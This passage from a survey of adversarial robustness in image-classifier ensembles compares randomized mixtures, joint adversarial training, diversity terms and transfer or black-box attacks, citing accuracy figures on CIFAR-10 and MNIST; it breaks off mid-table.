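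The result doesn't cover every voting method. Suppose an attack on three images fools each of three members on two of them, with a different pair for each member. Each image then fools two members, so a majority vote fails on all three images. Picking one member at random fails only two-thirds of the time, and its error rate can never exceed that of the worst member.

With more than two classes, a random choice between classifiers can beat every deterministic classifier. Suppose a cat, a dog and a fox sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the attacker can move each by half the length of a side. Any two can reach the midpoint between them, but no point is within reach of all three. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint one label, so it can be right about at most one animal at both midpoints that animal can reach, and the attacker can fool it on at least two of the three.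 Now suppose one classifier gives each midpoint the label of the corner before it clockwise, and another gives it the label of the corner after. The attacker can fool either classifier on all three animals, but an equal random choice between them is wrong only half the time. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several distributions with more than two classes in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk.

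Similar evidence comes from strategic classification, where people change their own data to get a favourable decision. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), mixtures of two decision trees beat the best single tree when such changes were neither very easy nor very hard to make. The paper leaves designing an efficient training method to future work.

These figures all describe a single attempt. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a random choice offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

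### How a better attack overturned the first mixture

Pinot and colleagues turned their theory into a method called boosted adversarial training. It adversarially trains one network, then trains another in the ordinary way on attacks made against the first. In their tests, the defender used the adversarially trained network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, the mixture had 55% accuracy under PGD adapted to it, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

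Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this version of PGD is unsuitable for attacking ensembles that choose a member at random. It follows a weighted sum of the members' gradients to raise their expected loss, but a step in that direction can fail to fool any of them. In the earlier example of two members with perpendicular gradients and a budget of 1, a step along the sum fools neither member, while a step along one member's gradient fools that member and makes a random choice wrong half the time.

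The ARC attack goes through the members in order, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. It adjusts the perturbation to try to fool each member and keeps the adjustment if the expected accuracy does not rise. For two ResNet-20 networks trained with the method of Pinot and colleagues, accuracy was 61.1% under the adapted PGD but only 40.7% under ARC, lower than the 45.7% that a single adversarially trained network kept under PGD. The mixture also did worse than the single network in the tests on four other architectures and three other datasets.

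Running the adapted PGD from ten random starts did not reveal the weakness. Measured accuracy rose slightly, to 63.0%, because the perturbation with the highest expected loss is not always the one that causes the most errors. Under ARC, the defender did best by always using the adversarially trained network. This training method therefore did not find a good mixture, though that doesn't contradict the theoretical result that good mixtures exist. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived conditions under which random ensembles help and proposed a boosting algorithm to train them.

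### Training that flips back and forth

An existence theorem also does not establish whether training converges. In the product game that motivates ExtraAdam, for example, gradient steps rotate around the equilibrium, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can fail in a different way, even with a linear classifier. In their game, the label $y$ is −1 or +1. Given the label, the input's features are independent, and feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$. The classifier minimises the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$ plus a penalty on large weights. The players alternate best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, and the classifier then finds the best weights for the attacked data.

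As in the linear game of Bose and colleagues, the best attack moves each feature by the full budget against the sign of its weight. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and a feature has mean 0.3 for the label +1. The classifier starts with a positive weight on this feature because higher values indicate that label.

1. The attack lowers the feature's mean to $0.3-0.5=-0.2$. In the attacked data, low values now indicate +1, so the best weight is negative.
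2. The next attack works against a negative weight and raises the mean to $0.3+0.5=0.8$. High values indicate +1 again, and the weight turns positive.

The cycle then repeats. An attack designed for the old weight makes the feature look useful with the new weight, and in the second step the feature looks even more useful than it does in clean data. The weight on a feature with mean 0.7 would not change sign, because the attacked mean is still positive at 0.2. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its mean is no larger than the attack budget. They proved that the weights never converge if there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

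### Why this game has a stable solution

The game still has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker moves the feature by 0.3 instead of 0.5, bringing its mean to zero. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the classifier gives it zero weight. Changing the feature no longer affects the loss, so the attacker has no reason to move it further. The attacker still moves robust features by the full budget. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which puts no weight on any non-robust feature.

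This equilibrium depends on the attacker making a change that gains it nothing. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, that change would carry a penalty, so the attacker would stop making it once the weight reached zero. The mean would return to 0.3, and the classifier would have a reason to use the feature again. The games also differ in their losses and allowed classifiers, but the attacker's reason to stop explains why a small penalty can remove the equilibrium.

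Balcan and colleagues found the robust classifier by putting the formula for the best attack into the training loss, which adds $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the hinge loss. Training then becomes ordinary minimisation, with no separate attack step. In a test with 2,000 weak features and one strong feature that was correct 70% of the time, this method reached 70% accuracy both with and without an attack. Alternating training reached 100% on clean data and 0% under attack.

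They also trained linear classifiers to separate zeros from ones in MNIST, with a budget of 64 on the 0–255 scale and five gradient steps per attack. After ten rounds, direct minimisation had about 80% accuracy under attack and alternating training about 20%. With one gradient step per attack, the two methods had similar accuracy. Compared with one step, alternating training lost about ten points of accuracy with two steps and nearly twenty with three.

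The one-step result, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising, follows from the formula. As long as no weight is zero, the gradient of the worst-case loss is the same as the gradient of the loss on attacked data with the attack held fixed, so the two methods take the same step. After that, alternating training keeps fitting an attack that no longer matches the weights.

Standard adversarial training of deep networks computes a new attack for every batch and then takes one training step, so this result does not show that it cycles. Cycling is a greater risk for methods that train a classifier for a long time on stored attacks. A learned attacker that changes slowly creates a similar risk, because the classifier can adapt to its current perturbations before the attacker responds.

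### What a diversity term adds

A diversity term makes the game harder to analyse because the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposite. The term also depends on pairs of ensemble members, so it isn't linear in the probabilities of choosing them. The theorem of Meunier and colleagues therefore does not apply.

The disagreement term can also pull members away from a robust solution. In the game of Balcan and colleagues, suppose there is one robust feature and one non-robust feature with mean 0.3, and the attack budget is 0.5. Two members trained only to resist attacks would both use only the robust feature, and their gradients would be identical. If one of them gave both features a weight of 1, the cosine between the gradients would fall from 1 to 0.71. But the attack shifts the non-robust feature's mean to −0.2, so that member's loss would rise by about 0.2 as long as its hinge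 loss is positive. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, the reward would outweigh this added loss if it were more than about 0.7 per unit of reduction in cosine.

This is an inference from a simplified game, not an experimental result. Image classifiers may have enough robust features for ensemble members to differ without using fragile ones. DVERGE lost white-box accuracy when its developers combined it with adversarial training, which is consistent with a conflict between diversity and robustness, but they attributed the loss to limited network capacity.

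Members may also switch back and forth between weaknesses instead of losing them. Suppose two members can each rely on either of two fragile patterns, stripes or colour, and each trains on attacks made against the other. If both rely on stripes, both see attacks that alter stripes, and both switch to colour. The next attacks then alter colour, and both switch back. Updating one member at a time could break the cycle, because one would switch while the other stayed with stripes. This too is an inference from the training rule. Testing it would require recording which attacks fool which members throughout training, because the final transfer rates cannot reveal a cycle.

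There is better evidence that weaknesses remain after training. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three published DVERGE networks and found that each kept about 87% accuracy under attacks made on the others but failed completely under attacks on itself. When they chose among the three at random, accuracy at a budget of 8 was 43.4% under the adapted PGD and 14.9% under ARC. If no perturbation could fool more than one member, a random choice would be right at least two-thirds of the time. At 14.9% accuracy, more than 2.5 of the three members were wrong on the average attacked image.

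### Remedies and the evidence for them

Bose and colleagues trained their attacker with extragradient steps, which counter the rotation in simple games. The steps' effect on a GAN's image quality is encouraging, but it does not show that they would stabilise an ensemble of classifiers or make it more robust. They also address a different problem from the sign flip, which comes from fitting an outdated attack too closely.

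Training the classifier on all past attacks together addresses the sign flip. In the example with mean 0.3 and budget 0.5, the first two attacks have means of −0.2 and 0.8, so the pooled mean is 0.3 and the weight is positive. The next three attacks each have a mean of −0.2, which brings the pooled mean to zero. The classifier then gives the feature no weight, as at the equilibrium. This is a form of fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour. Pinot and colleagues considered fictitious play impractical for image data because of the computation required.

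Several papers from 2025 prove convergence under assumptions that the ensemble game doesn't meet:

- *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium when both players are sufficiently wide two-layer networks with suitable random starting weights. The game must be convex in one network's output and concave in the other's. An attacker's perturbation affects the loss through the classifier, so the loss is generally not concave in it.
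- *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) studies a generator that writes difficult examples for a classifier of harmful text. A penalty keeps the generator close to a reference distribution, and the updates provably converge. The proof treats the players' probability distributions as directly adjustable, but training a network changes them only through its weights.
- *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains on one randomly chosen type of attack at each step. Its analysis assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and that the average frequencies of the attack types settle down.

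Finding the best probabilities for a mixture of already trained classifiers is much easier, because the worst-case loss is a convex function of those probabilities. Meunier and colleagues gave an algorithm that provably converges if it is given a nearly optimal attack at each step, although finding that attack is usually intractable. To train the networks as well, they used a heuristic that updates one randomly chosen network at a time on attacks against the whole mixture and periodically adjusts the probabilities. They reported a gain of more than one percentage point over ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, taking the better of two runs. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times with four.

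Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, proposed fully randomized adversarial training (FRAT), which updates all the networks and their probabilities together. At each step, every network takes a gradient step on the attacked images. If $L_j$ is network $j$'s loss on them, its probability $w_j$ becomes

$$w_j \leftarrow \frac{w_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta L_k}},$$

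where $\eta$ is a step size. With $\eta=1$, two equally likely networks with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 would get probabilities of 62% and 38%. The attacker adds random noise to PGD and, in theory, attacks the average of all past mixtures.

Xie and colleagues proved that an idealised version, which changes continuously instead of in steps, converges to a mixed equilibrium. The proof starts from a distribution that covers every possible setting of the networks' parameters. It also makes the parameters change more slowly as the training time $T$ grows, at a rate proportional to $1/T^2$, so each network hardly changes over the whole of training and convergence comes almost entirely from adjusting probabilities. With two to four networks, training must rely mostly on changing the parameters, and the proof gives little assurance that this converges. The attacks in the image experiments also targeted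 only the current mixture, so the experiments did not test the averaging over past strategies.

The table shows Xie and colleagues' results. An image counts as correct under attack only if the defence withstands two versions of AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD, both adapted to mixtures.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 80.6% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
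| Pinot and colleagues, two networks | 80.6% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Meunier and colleagues, four networks | 79.2% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT, two networks | 81.1% | 48.5% | 23.9% |
| FRAT, four networks | 81.6% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

FRAT with four networks improved accuracy under attack over a single network by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.3 points on CIFAR-100, without losing accuracy on clean images. Each training step on CIFAR-10 took more than four times as long. The gains may be overstated because both attacks follow the mixture's combined loss, the weakness Dbouk and Shanbhag had found in the adapted PGD. The comparison does not include ARC, which had lowered the accuracy of an earlier mixture by 20 points.

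## Training all members against a joint attack, 2019 to 2025

Most ensembles average their members' outputs, whereas FRAT picks one network at random for each image. Since 2019, several methods have trained averaging ensembles on attacks that cover all the members, jointly or one by one. These methods come closest to the general objective because the members also keep learning. Their attackers are searches such as PGD, not trained networks, and only some of the methods have a diversity term.

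### An attacker that reweights the members

An attacker who maximises the sum of the members' losses can leave one member unfooled, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one perturbation gives two members losses of 5 and 0.2, and another gives both a loss of 1.5. The first perturbation has the higher sum, but one member still assigns the true label a probability of 82%. The second lowers that probability to 22% for both members. With only two labels, both perturbations make the averaged output wrong, but only the second fools both members, so fooling every member is a stricter goal than fooling the ensemble.

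Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, gave each of the $K$ members a weight $w_i$ that changes during the attack. The weights add up to 1. If $L_i(\delta)$ is member $i$'s loss on the attacked image, the attack solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(\delta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2 .$$

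It alternates between one step for the perturbation and one for the weights:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\alpha\sum_i w_i\nabla L_i(\delta)\Big),\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i-\beta\Big(L_i(\delta)+\gamma\big(w_i-\tfrac1K\big)\Big).$$

A projection after each weight step keeps the weights non-negative and summing to 1. The members with the lowest losses gain weight, so the next perturbation step targets them most. The constant $\gamma$ limits this shift. If the losses stay fixed and no weight reaches zero, the weights settle at $w_i = 1/K + (\bar L - L_i)/\gamma$, where $\bar L$ is the average loss. With $\gamma=4$, two members with losses of 0.5 and 2.5 get weights of 75% and 25%. At $\gamma=0$ the most resistant member gets all the weight, which makes the search unstable, and a very large $\gamma$ gives plain averaging.

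Wang and colleagues tested the min-max attack on four digit classifiers with a perturbation budget of 0.2. It fooled all four at once on 90.2% of images, compared with 48.2% for averaging. Averaging fooled two of the classifiers on about 99% of images, but the other two stayed correct on 41% and 35%. On CIFAR-10, the min-max attack's average relative improvement was smaller, at 17%. The method provably approaches a stationary point if the losses are smooth, but that point may not be the strongest attack.

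### Concentrating on members not yet fooled

The min-max rule compares the members' losses, which can mislead when the members have different architectures. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) found that, across architectures, a network's cross-entropy had no clear relation to how often the attack fooled it. Their method instead checks at every step which members already give a wrong answer.

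It builds on a general technique for raising several objectives at once, which finds the shortest weighted average of the members' gradients $g_i$. A small step along that vector raises every member's loss, unless the vector has length zero. The technique's weakness is that it gives most of the weight to members with short gradients. If two perpendicular gradients have lengths of 1 and 0.1, the shorter one gets 99% of the weight. In a test on four adversarially trained networks, EfficientNet had by far the shortest gradients and received 53% of the weight on average. The attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%.

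The task-oriented version adds a penalty on weight given to members that the attack has already fooled. If members 1 to $s$ are wrong and members $s+1$ to $K$ are still right, the weights minimise

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i g_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\left[\sum_{i=1}^{s}w_i^2+\frac{1}{K-s}\Big(1-\sum_{i=s+1}^{K}w_i\Big)^2\right].$$

The bracket is zero when all the weight is on the members that are still right. The attack then moves the perturbation one step along the sign of the weighted gradient, as in PGD. Because $\lambda$ is finite, fooled members can keep a little weight, which helps keep them fooled.

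On the same four networks, at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, an attack that weighted the members equally fooled all of them at once on 28.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The rate was 25.2% for the basic multi-objective technique, 35.8% for the min-max attack, 38.0% for the task-oriented attack and 30.7% for AutoAttack, which treats the ensemble as a single model.

Bui and colleagues then trained two ensembles on these attacks. The table shows their accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD.

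| Attack used in training | Three MobileNets, clean | Attacked | ResNet-18, MobileNet and EfficientNet, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 80.4% | 32.8% | 86.5% | 37.4% |
| Min-max weights | 79.0% | 37.3% | 83.2% | 40.4% |
| Multi-objective | 79.4% | 33.0% | 82.0% | 37.5% |
| Task-oriented | 79.2% | 38.2% | 82.6% | 41.3% |

Reweighting the members improved robustness, but the min-max rule gave most of the gain, and the task-oriented rule added only about one point. The mixed ensemble also lost almost four points of clean accuracy. Robustness was measured only with PGD, so a stronger test could change the size of the gains. Although the training loss has no diversity term, training reduced the share of images on which PGD fooled every member, from 49.0% to 43.7% in the mixed ensemble.

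### Making some members deliberately unsure

When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, a member that splits its probability evenly between two labels does less harm than a confidently wrong one, which can change the ensemble's prediction by itself. If one member gives the true label 60% and another splits evenly between the true label and one other, the average still gives the true label 55%.

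Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, built a training loss on this idea. They attack each member separately and give the attacked images to all of them. Let $x'_i$ be the image attacked through member $i$, and $p$ the probability that member $n$ gives the true label on it. With the default weights, member $n$ minimises

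$$L(f_n(x),y)+L(f_n(x'_n),y)+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne n}\Big[p\,L(f_n(x'_i),y)-(1-p)\,\mathcal H(f_n(x'_i))\Big],$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy of the member's output. Every member learns to resist attacks on itself. On attacks made against another member, it trains towards the true label if it is already mostly right, and towards an even spread of probability if it is mostly wrong. Training treats $p$ as a constant, so a member cannot lower its loss by changing $p$ itself.

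The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet networks at a budget of 8. AutoAttack ran on 1,000 images.

| Training | Members | PGD, 250 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 41.4% | 16.1% |
| Adversarial training on joint attacks | 3 | 43.8% | 18.4% |
| The same with adaptive diversity promoting | 3 | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Promoting and demoting | 3 | 48.6% | 20.8% |

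The new loss did best under both attacks, but its lead over plain joint training shrank from 4.8 points under PGD to 2.4 under AutoAttack. Adaptive diversity promoting, which trains members to favour different wrong labels, helped under PGD but hurt slightly under AutoAttack. All four models scored more than 25 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so the PGD figures are a poor measure of their true robustness. With a smaller convolutional network, the new loss had a larger lead over joint training under AutoAttack, 31.9% to 25.5%.

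Bui and colleagues also counted how many members of a two-member ensemble were right on each attacked image. With adaptive diversity promoting, both members were right on 25.7% of images, and the ensemble was right on another 17.2% where one member was wrong. With Bui and colleagues' own loss, those figures were 39.9% and 5.6%. Attacks transferred more easily between members trained with this loss, yet the ensemble was more accurate, at 45.5% against 42.9%. Training without the terms for other members' attacks gave 43.3%, so those terms added about two points. They concluded that an ensemble cannot withstand white-box attacks unless each member withstands attacks aimed directly at it.

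Setting the loss to reward only uncertainty on other members' attacks made high entropy in the averaged output a sign of an attack. Clean accuracy for three ResNets also rose from 84.9% to 91.6%. The detection tests used PGD and two close variants. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to keep the members confident, as He and colleagues did against earlier detectors.

### Giving each hard example to one member

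In plain joint training, every member learns from every attack on the ensemble. Deng and Mu (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*, instead give each attacked image to a single member. Their method, interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), starts with an ensemble trained in some other way and attacks its combined output with PGD. It then ranks the $N$ members by the probability they give the true label on the attacked image, and the member ranked $r$ receives the image with probability

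$$\frac{2^{\,N-r}}{2^N-1}.$$

With three members, the best has a 57% chance, the next 29% and the worst 14%. Members therefore mostly train on attacks they already handle relatively well. A second term applies when the ensemble is wrong, and lowers the highest probability that any member gives any label. As printed, it includes the true label, so it could also penalise a member that is confidently right.

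Deng and Mu tested these choices on an ensemble of eight ResNet-20 networks first trained with adaptive diversity promoting. Under PGD, the complete iGAT method had 46.3% accuracy, compared with 42.6% when it allocated images at random and 41.3% when it favoured the worst member. Removing the second term reduced accuracy to 42.3%. Under AutoAttack, iGAT raised this ensemble's accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4%, but it raised DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the accuracy of one of the four methods they tried from 15.5% to 14.4%.

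They also proved a theorem about why an ensemble can beat a single network. It concerns ambiguous pairs, which are images with different labels so close together that a network with a smooth loss struggles to separate them. Suppose one network gives the right label 90% probability on a cat image and 40% on a nearby dog image, and a second network does the reverse. Each network mislabels one image, but their average gives the right label 65% probability on both.

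The theorem makes this precise for two fully connected networks under these conditions:

- The networks' loss curvature and a quantity computed from their weights stay below fixed limits.
- For each image in a pair, with probability at least 42.5%, a network gives that image the right label with a score of at least $0.5+1/J$. It also wrongly gives the other image the same label, with a score no higher than that. The constant $J>2$ also determines how close the images must be.
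- Labels other than the true one and the predicted one get at most an equal share of the remaining probability.

Under these conditions, combining two networks by averaging their outputs or taking the maximum gives a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than using one. The theorem is about error on the pairs without an attack, so it does not bound the error on adversarial examples. It also does not cover more than two members or the convolutional networks in the experiments.

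### Disagreement as a guide to training

The diversity methods reward members for differing. *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses the differences between members to weight the training images. If two members of a three-member ensemble disagree about an image, the third one's answer may decide whether the ensemble is right, so the paper's method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), gives that image more weight when it trains the third.

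CEAT attacks the whole ensemble and trains every member on the result. Let $h_b$ and $h_c$ be the probabilities that members $b$ and $c$ give the true label. On an attacked image $x'$, member $a$ minimises its cross-entropy plus

$$\mu\, e^{\mu|h_b(x')-h_c(x')|}\,\|f_a(x')-f_a(x)\|^2\;+\;\lambda\, e^{\lambda|h_b(x)-h_c(x)|}\,\|f_a(x)-y\|^2 .$$

The first term keeps the member's output on the attacked image close to its output on the clean one. The second keeps the clean output close to the true label. Both terms get more weight when the other members disagree. With $\mu=5$, other members that give the true label probabilities of 90% and 10% multiply the distance in the first term by $e^4$, or about 55, while members that agree leave it unchanged. The loss does not reward disagreement, and successful training may well reduce it.

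An earlier version sorted images by whether the two peers were right or wrong. That rule changes in jumps, and training with it was slow, so the final method uses the difference in probabilities, which changes smoothly.

The paper compares CEAT with six other methods on CIFAR-10, using three ResNet-20 networks. LAFED, one of the six, makes the members' internal features differ, and FASTEN reuses information from earlier in training. For its other white-box attacks, the paper reports a perturbation limit of 0.031, about 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

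| Method | Optimiser | Attack in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment loss | Shared Adam | Whole ensemble | 79.64% | 34.70% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | Shared Adam | Whole ensemble | 84.19% | 36.05% |
| TRS | Shared Adam | Whole ensemble | 80.38% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | Separate SGD | Individual members | 85.38% | 44.27% |
| LAFED | Separate SGD | Individual members | 86.94% | 46.04% |
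| FASTEN | Separate SGD | Individual members | 81.21% | 47.71% |
| CEAT, $\lambda=5$, $\mu=1$ | Separate SGD | Whole ensemble | 89.14% | 46.74% |
| CEAT, $\lambda=1$, $\mu=5$ | Separate SGD | Whole ensemble | 85.74% | 51.75% |

CEAT leads by four points, but it is also the only method that combines separate optimisers with attacks on the whole ensemble. The paper's ablation suggests that this combination matters more than the new terms. Under 20 steps of PGD, the ensemble had 56.36% accuracy without the new terms and 59.25% with them. FASTEN had 51.44%. Weighting images by disagreement added less than one point, whether or not the loss included the clean-image term. The paper did not repeat the ablation with AutoAttack.

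Adding the new terms to the other six methods gives a fairer comparison, because each method is then compared with its original version. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in every case, and it rose most where the original training was weakest. It went from 34.70% to 44.15% for gradient alignment loss but only from 47.71% to 48.57% for FASTEN.

Even the best of these ensembles is far behind the strongest single networks. By 2024, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues had reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with one network, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. That network was much larger and trained on many generated images, whereas three ResNet-20 networks have fewer than a million parameters in total, so the gap does not show that ensembles are worse at equal size.

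### What diversity means under attack

For ordinary ensembles with squared loss, diversity is defined exactly as the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. In *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied the same difference when each loss is the highest an attack can cause within its budget. They proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for two networks and one image, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The proof turns a hard logic puzzle into a pair of networks, with the puzzle's variables as inputs and its "and" and "or" as minimum and maximum operations.

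They therefore assumed, as the gradient methods do, that each member's output $f_j$ is linear near the image. For $m$ members with average output $\bar f$, true value $y$ and squared loss, this gives

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average member loss}-P-G-C,$$

$$P=\frac1m\sum_j(f_j-\bar f)^2,\qquad G=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{m}\sum_j\big(\|\nabla f_j\|^2-\|\nabla\bar f\|^2\big),$$

$$C=\frac{2\varepsilon}{m}\sum_j\big(\|\nabla f_j\|\,|f_j-y|-\|\nabla\bar f\|\,|\bar f-y|\big).$$

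Each loss is a model's loss under the worst attack on that model. The terms are prediction diversity, gradient diversity and cross diversity, which combines gradients with errors. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is Euclidean length if the budget limits Euclidean length, and the sum of absolute values if the budget limits the largest pixel change.

For example, two members might output 0.6 and 0.8 when the true value is 1, with perpendicular gradients of length 3 and a Euclidean attack budget of 0.1. Their average loss under attack is then 0.37, and the ensemble's is 0.26. Prediction diversity accounts for 0.010 of the difference, gradient diversity for 0.045 and cross diversity for 0.053. The last two account for more of the difference at larger budgets.

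The angle between members' gradients only partly determines the ensemble's loss. Guo and colleagues constructed two pairs of members with the same cosine between their gradients and the same average loss under attack, but the ensemble losses were 8 and 7.2. This supports the argument in *TRS* that angles are not enough, although that argument is about curvature, which Guo and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

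The ensemble's loss depends only on the average output $\bar f$ and its gradient. Adding some function to one member's output and subtracting it from another's leaves $\bar f$ unchanged, so any resulting increase in the three diversity terms comes with an equal increase in the members' average loss. The decomposition therefore does not show that more diversity makes an ensemble safer. Diversity helps only if the members can differ without their average loss rising by the same amount.

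For cross-entropy with two classes, the formula has only a gradient term and a cross term. The cross term compares the ensemble's probabilities on an image attacked through the whole ensemble with each member's probabilities on an image attacked through that member. Guo and colleagues' method, AdvEOAP, is designed to increase both terms. It attacks each member separately and trains that member on the attacked images. It also adds a diversity reward like that of adaptive diversity promoting, but measured on attacked images instead of clean ones.

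With eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 0.03, AdvEOAP kept 47.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while adaptive diversity promoting with adversarial training kept 42.2%. The diversity term again accounted for only a small part of the lead. Under a self-tuning version of PGD, AdvEOAP had 52.0% accuracy with the term and 50.8% without it, while the older method had 44.2%.

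### Why published scores disagree

Three of these papers report AutoAttack results for methods with the same names, at nearly the same budget on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Deng and Mu, 8 members | *Learning from Peers*, 3 members | Guo and colleagues, 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment loss | 36.8% | 34.7% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | 35.5% | 36.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 9.1% | 39.1% | 32.6% |
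| DVERGE | 39.2% | 44.3% | 1.7% |
| iGAT with adaptive diversity promoting | 40.4% | not tested | 12.1% |

Some of the differences arise because Guo and colleagues trained the first two methods without attacks, as in the original papers, whereas *Learning from Peers* added attacks on the whole ensemble. The zeros are consistent with the earlier finding that rewarding different outputs does not by itself give white-box robustness. The two figures for iGAT are harder to explain, since both papers used eight ResNet-20 networks. A method's rank in one paper is therefore weak evidence of its rank under another training recipe.

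Measured accuracy depends on the choice of attack as well. Guo and colleagues tested their iGAT ensemble against MORA, which also reweights an ensemble's members. On MNIST, the ensemble had 79.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but 50.2% under MORA, close to the 48.6% under AutoAttack.

### The cost of each extra member

Adversarially training an ensemble of $N$ members takes about $N$ times as much computation as training one. With ten PGD steps, each image needs ten gradient computations per member for the attack and one more for the update, or 33 for three members. AdvEOAP's diversity term adds computation proportional to $N^3$, but this is small for the ensembles in use. The 2021 method of Bui and colleagues scales less well, because every member trains on the clean image and on the attacks against each member. By the same count, it needs 42 computations for three members and 152 for eight,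 compared with 88 for plain joint training of eight.

Stronger attacks take longer to compute. In the 2023 tests with four members and 100 attack steps, making one adversarial example took 0.64 seconds with equal weights, 1.54 seconds with min-max weights and 1.96 seconds with the task-oriented rule. The developers had not optimised the code for speed.

Adding members often helps only slightly. In the 2021 tests, going from one network to three with plain joint training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points for the ResNets and 0.4 points for the smaller networks. A fourth ResNet-20 improved CEAT's accuracy by less than 1.5 points. In the 2023 paper, three MobileNets trained on the task-oriented attack had 38.2% accuracy under attack, versus 31.1% for a single adversarially trained MobileNet. But the mixed ensemble, at 41.3%, did no better than a single ResNet-18, which reached 42.1%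 and was almost four points more accurate on clean images. The single networks trained for twice as many passes and against longer attacks, so part of the difference may come from the training schedule.

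## What happens under transfer attacks, 2020 to 2026

Most of the accuracies for jointly trained ensembles were measured against attackers who can see every member. Researchers originally hoped diverse ensembles would resist attackers who can't see the members and must craft the attack on another model. In this literature, "transfer" refers to two different measurements, and good results on one are easy to mistake for good results on the other.

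### Between members and from outside

To test transfer between members, researchers craft an attack on one member and check whether it also fools another. This measures how much the members' weaknesses overlap. To test transfer from outside, they craft the attack on a surrogate that is not in the ensemble and check the ensemble's combined answer. Only this second test measures protection against an attacker who cannot inspect the ensemble.

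Attacks that don't transfer between an ensemble's members can still transfer from a separate surrogate model, as the earlier example shows. The two members there have perpendicular gradients, and each is fooled once its loss has risen by 0.8. At a budget of 1.2, an attack along one member's gradient leaves the other's loss unchanged, so it does not transfer. But if the attacker trains an ordinary surrogate on similar data, and it relies equally on the patterns that the two members use, its gradient points along the sum of theirs. A step of the same size in that direction fools both members.

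In the three-member DVERGE ensemble, attacks rarely transferred between members, but attacks from ordinary surrogate models fooled the whole ensemble on about half of the images.

In the LOTOS experiments, clipping raised the transfer rate between ensemble members but also made the ensemble more robust to attacks from outside surrogates, so a high transfer rate between members does not prove that an ensemble is weak.

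### Nine defences and an attacker who asks questions

Tramèr and colleagues reduced the white-box accuracy of adaptive diversity promoting to 0%, but left open whether it still worked against an attacker without access to the parameters. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested it and eight other recent defences against such attackers.

Their weaker attacker trains a surrogate on the original training data and never contacts the defence. The stronger one has some or all of the training images and replaces their labels with the defence's. It then trains a small convolutional network, its surrogate, on the relabelled images. For each image, it adds a copy shifted slightly along the surrogate's gradient, asks the defence to label the copy and retrains. Each round doubles the data, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images trains the fourth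 and last surrogate on 400,000. Both attackers then run six standard attacks on their surrogate.

Mahmood and colleagues trained three ResNet-56 networks with the diversity method, using the original code and settings. The ensemble's accuracy on clean images was 94.3%, compared with 92.8% for a single undefended ResNet-56. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a many-step attack with momentum, calculated from the published differences.

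| Attacker | One undefended network | Adaptive diversity promoting |
|---|---|---|
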